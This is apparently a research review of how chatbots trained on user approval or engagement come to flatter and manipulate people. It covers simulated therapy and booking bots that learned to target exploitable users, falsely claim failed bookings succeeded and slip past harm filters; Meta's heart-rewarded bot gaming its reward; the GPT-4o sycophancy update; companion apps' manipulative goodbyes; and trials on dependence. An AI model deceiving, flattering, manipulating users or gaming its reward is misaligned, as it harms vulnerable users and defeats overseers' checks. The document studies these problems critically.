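| Advice on a risky action | The pleasant experience that followed if the user went ahead | To leave out the drawbacks and nudge the user toward it |
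| Political questions | Agreement with the views the question implied | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion weights, learned similar behaviour.

In these first tests, every simulated user rewarded the behaviour in question. That is plausible for bookings, because no user could see that the tool had failed, but much less plausible for therapy, where many people would value an honest warning. Williams and colleagues therefore ran the therapy setting again with a mixture of users. Some users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded encouragement. The rest came across as independent and rewarded good advice.

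Even when only 2 percent of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else suitable advice. This earned the highest total rating, because the other 98 percent would have rated such encouragement lower. The chatbot learned to do this even without being told that these users were gullible, but the two groups had to differ in some way it could detect, and real people may not reveal their weaknesses so consistently.

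In an A/B test of such a chatbot, ratings would rise slightly, and nearly all the conversations staff happened to read would look fine.

### Why the fixes fell short

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. The therapy chatbot remained about as harmful even when safety examples made up three quarters of the training data. However, its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity improved, which made the problem harder to detect. These tests were already poor at finding it. Chatbots trained on exploitable users often scored much like the original model, and when only 2 percent of users were exploitable, the scores did not differ.

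They then used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. They tried several filters, including one that graded harm from one to five and one that treated the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter caught this less often, and a user would be less likely to notice it than a missing ticket.

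The filter removed a large share of conversations in most settings, so the chatbot learned mainly from borderline cases that passed. In the therapy and political settings, training on these cases was enough to make the chatbot produce replies that the filter would have rejected. A company could therefore remove every plainly harmful example and still make its model more harmful through training.

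Reading the chatbot's reasoning was also an unreliable check. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

The simulation shows what training can do with exploitable ratings, but not how common such ratings are. In the setting about risky actions, Williams and colleagues assumed that users would enjoy the result, which they called unrealistic. The simulated conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges, because training on longer ones was unstable. The results therefore provide little evidence about how a companion might change over months with the same person.

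### What real users' ratings favour

Evidence from real users has since supported part of this account. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They used a language model to flag conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgment or take over decisions that should reflect their values. All three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

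When the transcript suggested that harm had actually followed, people who appeared to have adopted a false belief still gave an above-average share of thumbs-up. But ratings were well below average when people had acted on the chatbot's advice or moral judgments in ways that went against their own values, and they often expressed regret. Someone might send a message that Claude had drafted and then say it didn't sound like them. Ratings can therefore teach a chatbot to avoid mistakes that users notice, but they do little to stop it from misleading users who like its answers.

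In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs. People who leave ratings may differ from those who don't, and Sharma and colleagues could not see how the same user would have rated a different reply.

They also tested a reward model of the kind used to train Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the chatbot to overstep, generated 32 replies to each and used the reward model to choose among them. Stronger selection barely changed the share of harmful replies. Users' raw thumbs ratings favoured harmful conversations, but this reward model did not clearly favour them, though it also did little to discourage them. This suggests that a company can limit the damage by combining approval with other goals.

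Nobody appears to have repeated Williams and colleagues' full cycle of ratings and retraining with real people in therapy-like conversations. Williams and colleagues thought this would be very costly and could be unethical. But companies have trained chatbots on users' approval in ordinary products and reported some of the results.

### How hearts taught a chatbot to say goodbye

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, can press and hold a reply to leave a heart, and do so for about one reply in a thousand. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart, then used that model to train a version of Llama 3.

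Meta chose hearts partly because they were an early sign of which users would come back. If the share of a new user's first-day replies with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the person would still be active in the second week were 8 percent higher, compared with 5 percent for thumbs-up. However, people who already liked the assistant may simply have left more hearts.

Han and colleagues trained three versions, varying only the weight on hearts. In each, the reward for helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and the reward for safety 0.3.

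| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | n/a | n/a | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The hearts come from a live A/B test with about a million prompts for each version, while a reward model produced the helpfulness scores. The larger gain is 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The smaller gain could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 19 percent.

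Both tuned versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. People tended to leave a heart as they finished a conversation, and in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye before the conversation was over. In one example, a user said hello and the tuned chatbot replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. The most heavily tuned version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish.

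Peng and colleagues rewarded a chatbot for keeping simulated users from leaving, and it learned to ask about their day. Meta's chatbot, rewarded for hearts, learned to stop asking. This is reward hacking, but it works against long conversations. Companies that say they train on "user feedback" may therefore be teaching their chatbots opposite habits.

How a company charges could still affect which of these habits its chatbot keeps. A company that charges by the minute might reject a version that says goodbye early, while one that charges a flat fee might keep it as long as people came back. Han and colleagues did not report whether conversations became shorter or whether more people returned, so neither company could make that decision from the published results.

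Training on hearts also made the chatbot more cheerful, and it used more exclamation marks. The increase in hearts was largest in roleplay, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model tended to give lower scores to justified refusals and was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, both of which could encourage sycophancy. But Han and colleagues did not test whether the chatbot agreed more often with users who were wrong, so their evidence of flattery is much weaker than their evidence of a change in tone.

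### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT is better evidence about flattery. The company released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot, over 24 and 25 April. Users soon posted examples of extravagant praise. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, ChatGPT endorsed one user's decision to stop taking medication. When another user reported having stopped medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT said it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

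OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gave a fuller explanation. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and more recent data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

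Training can come to favor flattery without anyone intending it, as an invented example shows. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply one point above a flattering one, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score the flattering reply two points higher. If the ratings have a weight of 0.2 and the main signal 0.8, the honest reply wins by 0.4 points. If the scores stay the same but the weight on the ratings rises to 0.4 and the weight on the main signal falls to 0.6, the flattering reply wins by 0.2 points.

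OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed to the problem, but how much is unknown.

OpenAI's standard evaluations before release found no serious problem, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of the release checks tested for. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the testers' impressions and released the model.

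Those A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so OpenAI was judging the model partly by the same kind of approval it had just added to the training. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will pass such a test. Meta's version 12 failed its A/B test because engagement fell, but OpenAI's update pleased the users who tried it.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That may reduce flattery that people tire of, but participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments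 said they were more willing to return to the chatbot that flattered them.

According to Fortune, the update reached both free and paying users. None of them paid by the minute, so a longer conversation brought OpenAI little or no direct income. The company still released a model that flattered people and encouraged some of them to act impulsively. This is the strongest case for thinking that the training signal affects sycophancy more than the price does. Banning per-minute charges would not have prevented the update, but testing for sycophancy might have.

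Commercial pressure can still influence how much a company relies on approval. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* (2025) reported that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o heavily on users' choices between pairs of replies. ChatGPT collected millions of these choices a day. Early versions trained this way had improved little in science or reasoning, but people liked the model, so engineers kept training later updates on these choices, even though some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

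Any company that competes for users has this motive, even if it charges a flat fee. In late 2025, months after the rollback, OpenAI was under growing pressure from Google. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, which cited the Journal's reporting.

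## Which replies keep people talking in companion apps?

Outsiders can rarely see which signals a companion app learns from, but they can check whether its replies are the kind that a reward for longer conversations would favour. Replies to goodbyes are a good place to look because the user has just said they want to stop, so a reply that keeps them talking is hard to explain as an attempt to help.

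De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They searched about 25,700 logged conversations for 60 expressions such as "goodbye" and "gtg". At least one appeared in 23 percent of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12 percent of conversations with two newer companions. The share was over half in the longest conversations, partly because a longer conversation is more likely to include one of the expressions somewhere.

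### How six apps answered a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues then collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each of six popular companion apps. They call these "1,200 real farewells", but OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user in every chat. It exchanged four messages with the companion, then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, and they agreed almost every time.

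| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye | Advertisements | Paid extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No | Yes |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

The average is 37.4 percent for the five apps other than Flourish. An earlier version of the paper gave 43 percent, and the discussion in the October 2025 version still has "nearly half", apparently left over from an earlier draft. The researchers probably recounted or reclassified some replies. Leaving out Flourish doesn't explain the drop, since including it would lower the average further, to 31 percent. De Freitas has since used the lower figure. The announcement of an August 2026 talk, HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), gives it as "over one-third".

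The manipulative replies used six tactics, and some replies combined two. The most common was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies expressed hurt at being abandoned, pressed the user to answer a question, hinted at something the user would miss, described physically holding the user back, or carried on as if the user had not said goodbye.

Flourish, a wellness app, used none of these tactics, which shows that a companion app can let users leave without trying to keep them talking. It is run by a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a social purpose as well as profit. It differs from the other five apps in its purpose, its legal form and its lack of paid extras, so the audit can't show which of these explains why it didn't use the tactics.

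### What happened when people tried to leave

To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes with Jessie, a chatbot they built on GPT-4, and then send a goodbye. Jessie answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a single exchange that ended in one of these ways and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines the results with each tactic's share of the manipulative replies in the audit.

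| Reply to the goodbye | Share in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | n/a | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user by the arm | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
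| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people talking longer than the neutral farewell did. The hint of one more thing worked best and produced the paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times in messages after a goodbye. The multiple is large because people who got a neutral farewell sent almost no messages. In absolute terms, the hint added about three messages and 82 seconds.

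At Just Like Me's rate of $1.99 a minute, 82 seconds would be worth $2.72 per goodbye. But the participants were paid to take part, and a caller paying by the minute might hang up sooner. They had also known Jessie for only 15 minutes and said goodbye because the experiment told them to. Someone attached to a companion might stay much longer, or might have learned to ignore the trick.

In much of the extra conversation, people were still trying to leave. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. In 75 percent of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and 43 percent of participants answered politely. "You have been more than enough," one reassured the chatbot. Everyone in the sample whose chatbot had hinted at one more thing showed curiosity about it, usually by asking what it was.

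Participants also rated how they had felt when the manipulative reply arrived. Curiosity helped to explain why the hint led to more messages, more words and more time. Anger helped to explain the extra messages and words after all five replies, but not the extra time, which fits people sending a quick protest. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the increase. These explanations are less certain than the increase, because the experiment assigned the replies at random but not the feelings, and participants rated their feelings only after the conversation ended.

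Another experiment, with 1,160 people, tested the hint after either five or fifteen minutes of conversation. It worked equally well in both cases, so it doesn't require much of a relationship with the chatbot.

### The cost to the company

In the profit model, a hook that lengthens conversations is profitable for a company that charges by the minute only if it doesn't drive too many customers away. People's stated intentions suggest that some of these replies would. People who read the grabbing or pleading replies were much more inclined to quit the app, warn others about it and hold the company legally liable. The hint of one more thing did not differ significantly from a neutral farewell on any of these measures.

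A company that kept whatever lengthened conversations and dropped whatever drew complaints would therefore end up using the hint. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are "not very good at detecting" this kind of manipulation. They detected some of it, rating the hint as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but apparently didn't mind enough to want to leave. According to the HBS AI Institute announcement, curiosity is less effective at keeping people talking when they suspect an intention to manipulate them.

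Reading one goodbye exchange with a fictional app is a weak test of whether someone would cancel a subscription. No published experiment has followed real users through months of such goodbyes and counted how many quit.

### Trained behaviour, written prompts or borrowed fiction

The audit doesn't show what caused the manipulative replies. De Freitas and colleagues list training for engagement, developers' prompts and side effects of fine-tuning as possible causes. The chatbots may also be imitating the novels and online roleplay that language models learn from, where a lover who hears "I'm off now" seldom just says goodbye. The reply in which the chatbot grabs the user's arm puts the action between asterisks, as people do in roleplay.

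On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters that the app displayed, many of them written by users. If a user had described a character as a jealous boyfriend, the model could reply jealously to a goodbye even if nobody had trained it for engagement. The description could also have helped make the character popular. In that case, the app's rankings would have selected for clinging, even if the user who wrote the character was only copying a novel.

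The mix of tactics fits poorly with the idea that apps train mainly for longer conversations. If the apps' manipulative replies had the effects measured in the experiment, they would produce about 1.5 extra messages per goodbye on average, while using only the hint would produce 3.6. A system tuned closely to keep people talking after a goodbye should use the hint most of the time, yet it made up only 16 percent of the manipulative replies. Real users may respond differently from those in the experiment.

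Chai had the lowest share of manipulative goodbyes among the five apps with paid extras, even though it is the only company in the audit that has described selecting replies for whether users keep writing. But its published method dates from 2023, and the researchers reached its chatbots through a programming interface that may not have used the same selection. Chai's reward models also scored every reply in a conversation, and very few replies are answers to a goodbye.

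A cleaner test would compare one model before and after training for engagement, using the same character and the same goodbyes. Companies could run it easily, but outsiders would need access to both versions.

### Romance and claims of sentience in long conversations

The audit stopped after one goodbye. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined much longer histories, totaling 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. All the logs contained signs of delusional thinking. Some users believed they had discovered faster-than-light travel or woken a conscious being. One died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

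Moore and colleagues used a language model to mark each message for 28 features, such as romantic interest or a chatbot's claim to have feelings. In a sample that people also checked, the model agreed with the human majority 78 percent of the time. For each feature, they then estimated how many more messages followed a message with that feature, accounting for how far through the conversation it appeared.

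Conversations continued for more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages. Chatbots' claims to be sentient also predicted longer conversations, apparently by more than half. Conversations also tended to be longer when chatbots told users that their ideas had historic or cosmic importance, which they did in 37.5 percent of their messages. This pattern is consistent with the idea that emotional escalation holds people's attention.

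Romantic messages could predict longer conversations even if they didn't cause them. Suppose a person has ten 20-message chats about recipes and one 400-message chat with a chatbot they love. In that history, romantic messages will predict that much more conversation will follow, even if the person would have kept talking without romantic replies. Longer conversations may also lead to more romantic replies. Moore and colleagues suggest that a model's safeguards may weaken as a conversation grows, which would have this effect.

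Users often expressed romantic interest first. In the three messages after a user did so, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too. Many participants also feared losing "their" chatbot and devised rituals to carry its personality from one conversation to the next. That fear gives a person reason to stay in a single thread for weeks, which would make romantic conversations longer even if the person's total use didn't increase.

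The logs of these 19 people can't show how common such spirals are. Participants came from a support group, from journalists' referrals and from people who answered a call about harm, and the researchers excluded logs without evidence of delusion. The study also had no comparison group, so romantic messages may predict long conversations just as strongly among people who come to no harm.

Moore and colleagues say little about prices. They report that 81 percent of the chats were with GPT-4o, although they couldn't identify the model for nine of the participants. OpenAI's flattering update was to GPT-4o, which ChatGPT users didn't pay for by the minute. The researchers found sycophancy in more than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages, but their definition includes summarizing what the user has just said, which good listeners also do.

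### People who tried to leave

In interviews that Chen and Hiniker published in September 2026, six of the sixteen young adults had ended a relationship with an AI companion. One of the six had been with a Character.AI character that another user had based on a mentally ill man in a book she hadn't read. He was a gentleman at first, but later insulted her and objected to her wearing a dress to a party. When she tried to break up with him, he said he would kill himself if she left. She knew he wasn't real, but the threat scared her enough that she is afraid to try another AI relationship. The book is a likely source of the threat, so it may not have come from training for engagement.

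Another participant decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed the support, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. When she logged in years later to find excerpts for the study, the companion told her it had missed her. But the same companion had earlier encouraged her wish to go out and meet people, while adding that she would always have it. A third participant tried to leave Kindroid and went back because its animated characters seemed so alive, not because of anything a character had said.

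One participant said her AI boyfriend on the app BIMOBIMO would block her during arguments, and she had to win him back. "When you're arguing, you'll use up your limits really fast," she said, and then she had to pay for more messages. Arguments on that app can make money for the company, much as stalling callers did for the psychic lines. Her account doesn't show that the company noticed this effect or selected for it, and a user who talked happily for just as long would reach the same paywall.

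Similar replies came from products that don't charge for each message. When a man told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying, it asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked why it was worried. Other participants had partners on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, which are also general assistants. Sixteen interviews can't show whether clinging replies are rarer in general assistants than in companion apps.

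### CarynAI

Charging by the minute should give a company the strongest reason to prolong a conversation. CarynAI, a voice chatbot on the messaging app Telegram, was sold as a virtual girlfriend at a dollar a minute. The company Forever Voices built it in 2023 from GPT-4 and 2,000 hours of videos of the Snapchat influencer Caryn Marjorie, then 23, on whom it was modelled.

Caryn Marjorie's $1-a-minute "virtual girlfriend" bot took in $71,610 in its first week of testing, according to an income statement seen by Sternlicht (2023, *A 23-year-old Snapchat influencer used OpenAI's technology*). It had about 1,000 users, so the average user bought about 72 minutes. After the public launch and heavy publicity, Marjorie's business manager claimed six-figure revenue in 48 hours (Sternlicht, 2023, *The $1-a-minute 'virtual girlfriend' bot has seen a surge in users*).

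Some people spent far more than the average. Marjorie said in the Los Angeles Times' *Thousands chatted with this AI ‘virtual girlfriend.’ Then things got even weirder* (2023) that fans had spent "thousands of dollars in a matter of days", and $2,000 would buy 33 hours. One fan had built a shrine-like wall of photographs of her with the bot's encouragement. She said this was why the service admitted only 500 new users a day. In the same article, the consultant Amy Webb warned that charging for time would reward a bot for being too obedient, such as by listening passively while a user described disturbing fantasies.

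The conversations soon turned sexual. Marjorie had said that the bot didn't engage with sexual advances, but Sternlicht found that it readily engaged once she raised the subject, though it didn't raise it first. An article in The Conversation reports that CarynAI later began to prompt sexual conversations itself. Marjorie and the developers said this had surprised them. Sternlicht found that hard to believe because the product's appeal was partly sexual.

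According to a May 2023 report carried by Jewish World Review, Forever Voices set its bot to wind down a conversation after about an hour and invite the user to return later, but there was no hard limit, and some people talked for hours a day. John Meyer, the company's founder, told Sternlicht that at two hours a day the developers "might" start training the bot to slow down. Because the company charged a dollar a minute, even the wind-down reduced its revenue unless it brought people back more often.

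CarynAI stopped working on 23 October 2023, shortly after police arrested Meyer on suspicion of trying to set fire to his apartment, according to 404 Media's *Users Can't Speak to Viral AI Girlfriend CarynAI*. Marjorie ended her relationship with Forever Voices and sold the rights to another company, BanterAI, whose version was meant to be friendly rather than romantic. Users still shared dark sexual fantasies with it, and it played along. Marjorie closed it in early 2024 because she felt she had lost control of it. So neither version shut down because customers were tired of paying by the minute.

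The case shows that people will pay by the minute for long and increasingly intense conversations with a chatbot, and that a company can quickly earn a lot from them. It doesn't show that the price made the bot sexual. The bot was already having sexual conversations after about a week of charging, which left little time to learn from what users paid for. It ran on a model that OpenAI had trained, its developers had cast it as a girlfriend, and many users pushed it toward sexual conversations. Companions sold by subscription also have such conversations. To isolate the effect of the price, someone would have had to offer the same bot for a flat fee.

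### Comparing apps by how they charge

No published study appears to compare chatbots' replies under different ways of charging. The audit of goodbyes comes closest, because De Freitas and colleagues noted which apps carried advertisements and sold extras. Of the five commercial apps, the three with advertisements were the two that used manipulative goodbyes most often and Chai, which used them least often. All five sold extras, and the researchers didn't separate apps that charge for each message from those that charge a flat fee. With so few apps, differences in their characters, models and users could easily hide an effect of pricing or create a false one.

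A convincing test would randomly assign new users of one app to a per-minute price or a flat fee, train a separate model on each group's conversations, and compare how the two models reply to the same goodbye messages. Comparing the replies each group received before any retraining would also show whether the groups had simply been asking for different things.

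## Does heavier use leave people dependent or worse off?

A chatbot that delays someone's goodbye by a minute and a half does little harm. The more serious criticism of time-based revenue is that heavier use over weeks or months leaves people dependent, lonelier or less satisfied with one another. Researchers have tested parts of this claim in randomised trials lasting three or four weeks, and have looked for longer effects in surveys.

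### How researchers measure dependence

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used two questionnaires. One measured emotional dependence, meaning distress at being apart from the chatbot and a sense of needing it. The other measured problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that damages other parts of a person's life.

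Minutes of use don't measure whether people are dependent on a chatbot or worse off for using it. A heavy user may treat it as a hobby and be able to stop without distress, while someone who talks to a companion chatbot for ten minutes every night might struggle to sleep without it.

### A month with ChatGPT

Fang and colleagues, at MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choosing.

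In the first version of Fang and colleagues' paper, from March 2025, people who used either voice mode ended the month less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, after adjusting for time spent. The abstract of the revised version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. There is still a correlation between choosing to use the chatbot more and having worse outcomes, whichever condition people were in. In the first version, heavier users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable at the end of the month, even after adjusting for their scores at the start.

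People assigned to the expressive voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day on average, about 40 percent longer than the 4.4 minutes for text, with no detectable difference in dependence or loneliness. This is the closest the trial came to testing whether a chatbot that keeps people talking longer also harms them, but it is a weak test because the difference was under two minutes a day and voice differs from text in other ways. Even the heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes a day, slightly less than the average OpenCharacter's developer gave for that site. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT for a month was better or worse than not using it.

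Heavy use can be correlated with loneliness even if the chatbot has no effect. Suppose 60 of 100 lonely people use a chatbot heavily, but only 20 of 100 people who aren't lonely do. Then 75 percent of heavy users are lonely, compared with 33 percent of light users. Adjusting for loneliness at the start of a study removes much of this problem, but not all. For example, a person whose relationship ends in the second week will probably become lonelier and may also talk to the chatbot more. OpenAI described the link between extended daily use and worse outcomes as a correlation, not a cause.

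### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. People usually want what they like, but they sometimes keep wanting things they enjoy less and less. A company that charges for use makes money when people want to keep using its product, whether or not they still enjoy it.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether chatbots can separate the two. They used a steering vector, a list of numbers they added to or subtracted from a language model's internal activity while it wrote. Adding the full vector made the model warm and eager for a relationship, and it simulated emotions and claimed lived experience. Subtracting the vector made the model cold and formal. Five settings between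 these extremes served as different doses.

For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional and personal topics or British politics.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking versions compared with relationship-avoiding ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was (0–100) | +7.4 points |
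| How likeable it was (0–100) | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was (0–100) | No significant difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended (0–100) | +6.0 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after a month | No difference (0.00 standard deviations) |
| Social health after a month | No significant difference (+0.04 standard deviations) |

People's liking for the relationship-seeking versions faded. They rated these versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month in every group, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions, while people's sense that the chatbot understood them declined.

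Kirk and colleagues also looked at individual changes over the month. In 23 percent of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, a pattern they call a signal of dependency formation. They estimated that talking to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one increased the share of people showing this pattern by about 4 percentage points, or one extra person in every 23. When people also discussed emotional topics instead of politics, the increase was about 9 points, or one in every 11.

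This is the best experimental evidence that a chatbot's manner can make people want to keep talking to it after the pleasure has faded. It still falls short of showing dependence in the clinical sense. The pattern describes the direction of change, so it could include someone whose sadness rose slightly from a low level. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Because the researchers fixed the schedule, participants could not show that they wanted more by talking for longer.

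Kirk and colleagues gave people one chance to act on their feelings. At the end of the study, they could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye. Forty-four percent did, but people who used the relationship-seeking versions were not significantly more likely on average to say goodbye than those who used the cold ones.

People who spent the month on emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional-topics group did no worse than a separate group who had talked to a chatbot only once, at the start of the month. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations may have made people miss out on a benefit they could have had elsewhere, rather than harming them directly. They did not randomly assign people to the month-long study or the single conversation, so the comparison between those two groups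 is less reliable than those in the table.

### Three weeks of agreement

Sycophancy had a small effect on how people felt about their social lives in a trial by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, 2026). They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to no chatbot or to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one, all running on the same version of GPT-4o. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it in twelve sessions over three weeks.

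At the end of the study, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied about 56 percent of the time. People with the sycophantic chatbot didn't spend less time with other people. They still preferred friends and family to the chatbot for advice, but by a smaller margin than the neutral group did.

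In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot led participants to expect that it would take more effort for a friend, partner or relative to understand them. It also made them more likely to feel they had already talked the matter through enough. Both effects were small, at 0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations.

Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged one another. In the neutral group, people felt more understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points on a 7-point scale. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points, and people with a smaller gap tended to be less satisfied socially. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't manipulate the gap directly.

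The researchers chose topics where the user was considering something unwise, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, so flattery was more likely to do harm than it would be in a chat about recipes. The drop in satisfaction is also relative to a neutral chatbot, so it doesn't show that people would have been happier with no chatbot. People felt better after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than after either of the others, but the three chatbots did not differ in their effect on emotional well-being over the three weeks.

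### Relief from loneliness

De Freitas, whose team audited the companion apps' goodbyes, has also published evidence in the apps' favour. He and other co-authors found that AI companions can reduce loneliness about as much as interacting with a person does, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. That much relief would be worth having for someone who has nobody to call at three in the morning and would otherwise have no conversation.

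This is compatible with the trials that found no lasting benefit. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, the relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood right after a conversation by 2.5 points out of 100 more than the cold versions did, but the improvement shrank over the month, with no detectable benefit to emotional or social health. A companion that relieves loneliness for an evening without reducing it over a month gives people a reason to keep coming back. A company would profit from that under almost any pricing model, even if nobody had designed the product to work that way.

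*Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) collected diaries and interviews from 24 adults who used general assistants for emotional support at least once a week. All of them valued the convenience, and one wrote that "it's there whenever I'm in trouble". The study recruited people who already used chatbots often and took no mental-health medication, so its sample favours users who find this kind of support helpful. The logs of delusional conversations that Moore and colleagues studied have the opposite bias, because those participants came forward after harm had occurred.

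### What surveys of users show

The trials mostly gave ordinary adults a chatbot they had not chosen. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, instead surveyed 1,131 American adults who already used Character.AI, half of them for more than a year. Of these, 237 also donated their chats, a total of 464,687 messages.

About 12 percent said companionship was their main reason for using the app, and they reported lower well-being than other users. Zhang and colleagues found that this gap was wider among people who used the app intensively or who told their chatbots more about themselves. Combining the coefficients in their models shows how each habit related to well-being within the two groups:

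| Predicted change in well-being score with a higher level of | People mainly seeking companionship | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity of use | −0.01 | +0.30 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.30 | +0.08 |

Among companionship seekers, heavy and light users reported almost the same well-being, while among other users, heavy users reported higher well-being than light users. Companionship seekers who told the chatbot more about themselves reported lower well-being. The survey's measure of "intensity" covered more than time spent, because most of its questions asked how attached people felt to their chatbots and how much the chats were part of their routine.

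Neither pattern appeared when Zhang and colleagues identified companionship from how people described their chatbots instead of from their stated main reason for using them. The link between companionship and lower well-being was more consistent, appearing with both of these measures and in the donated chats.

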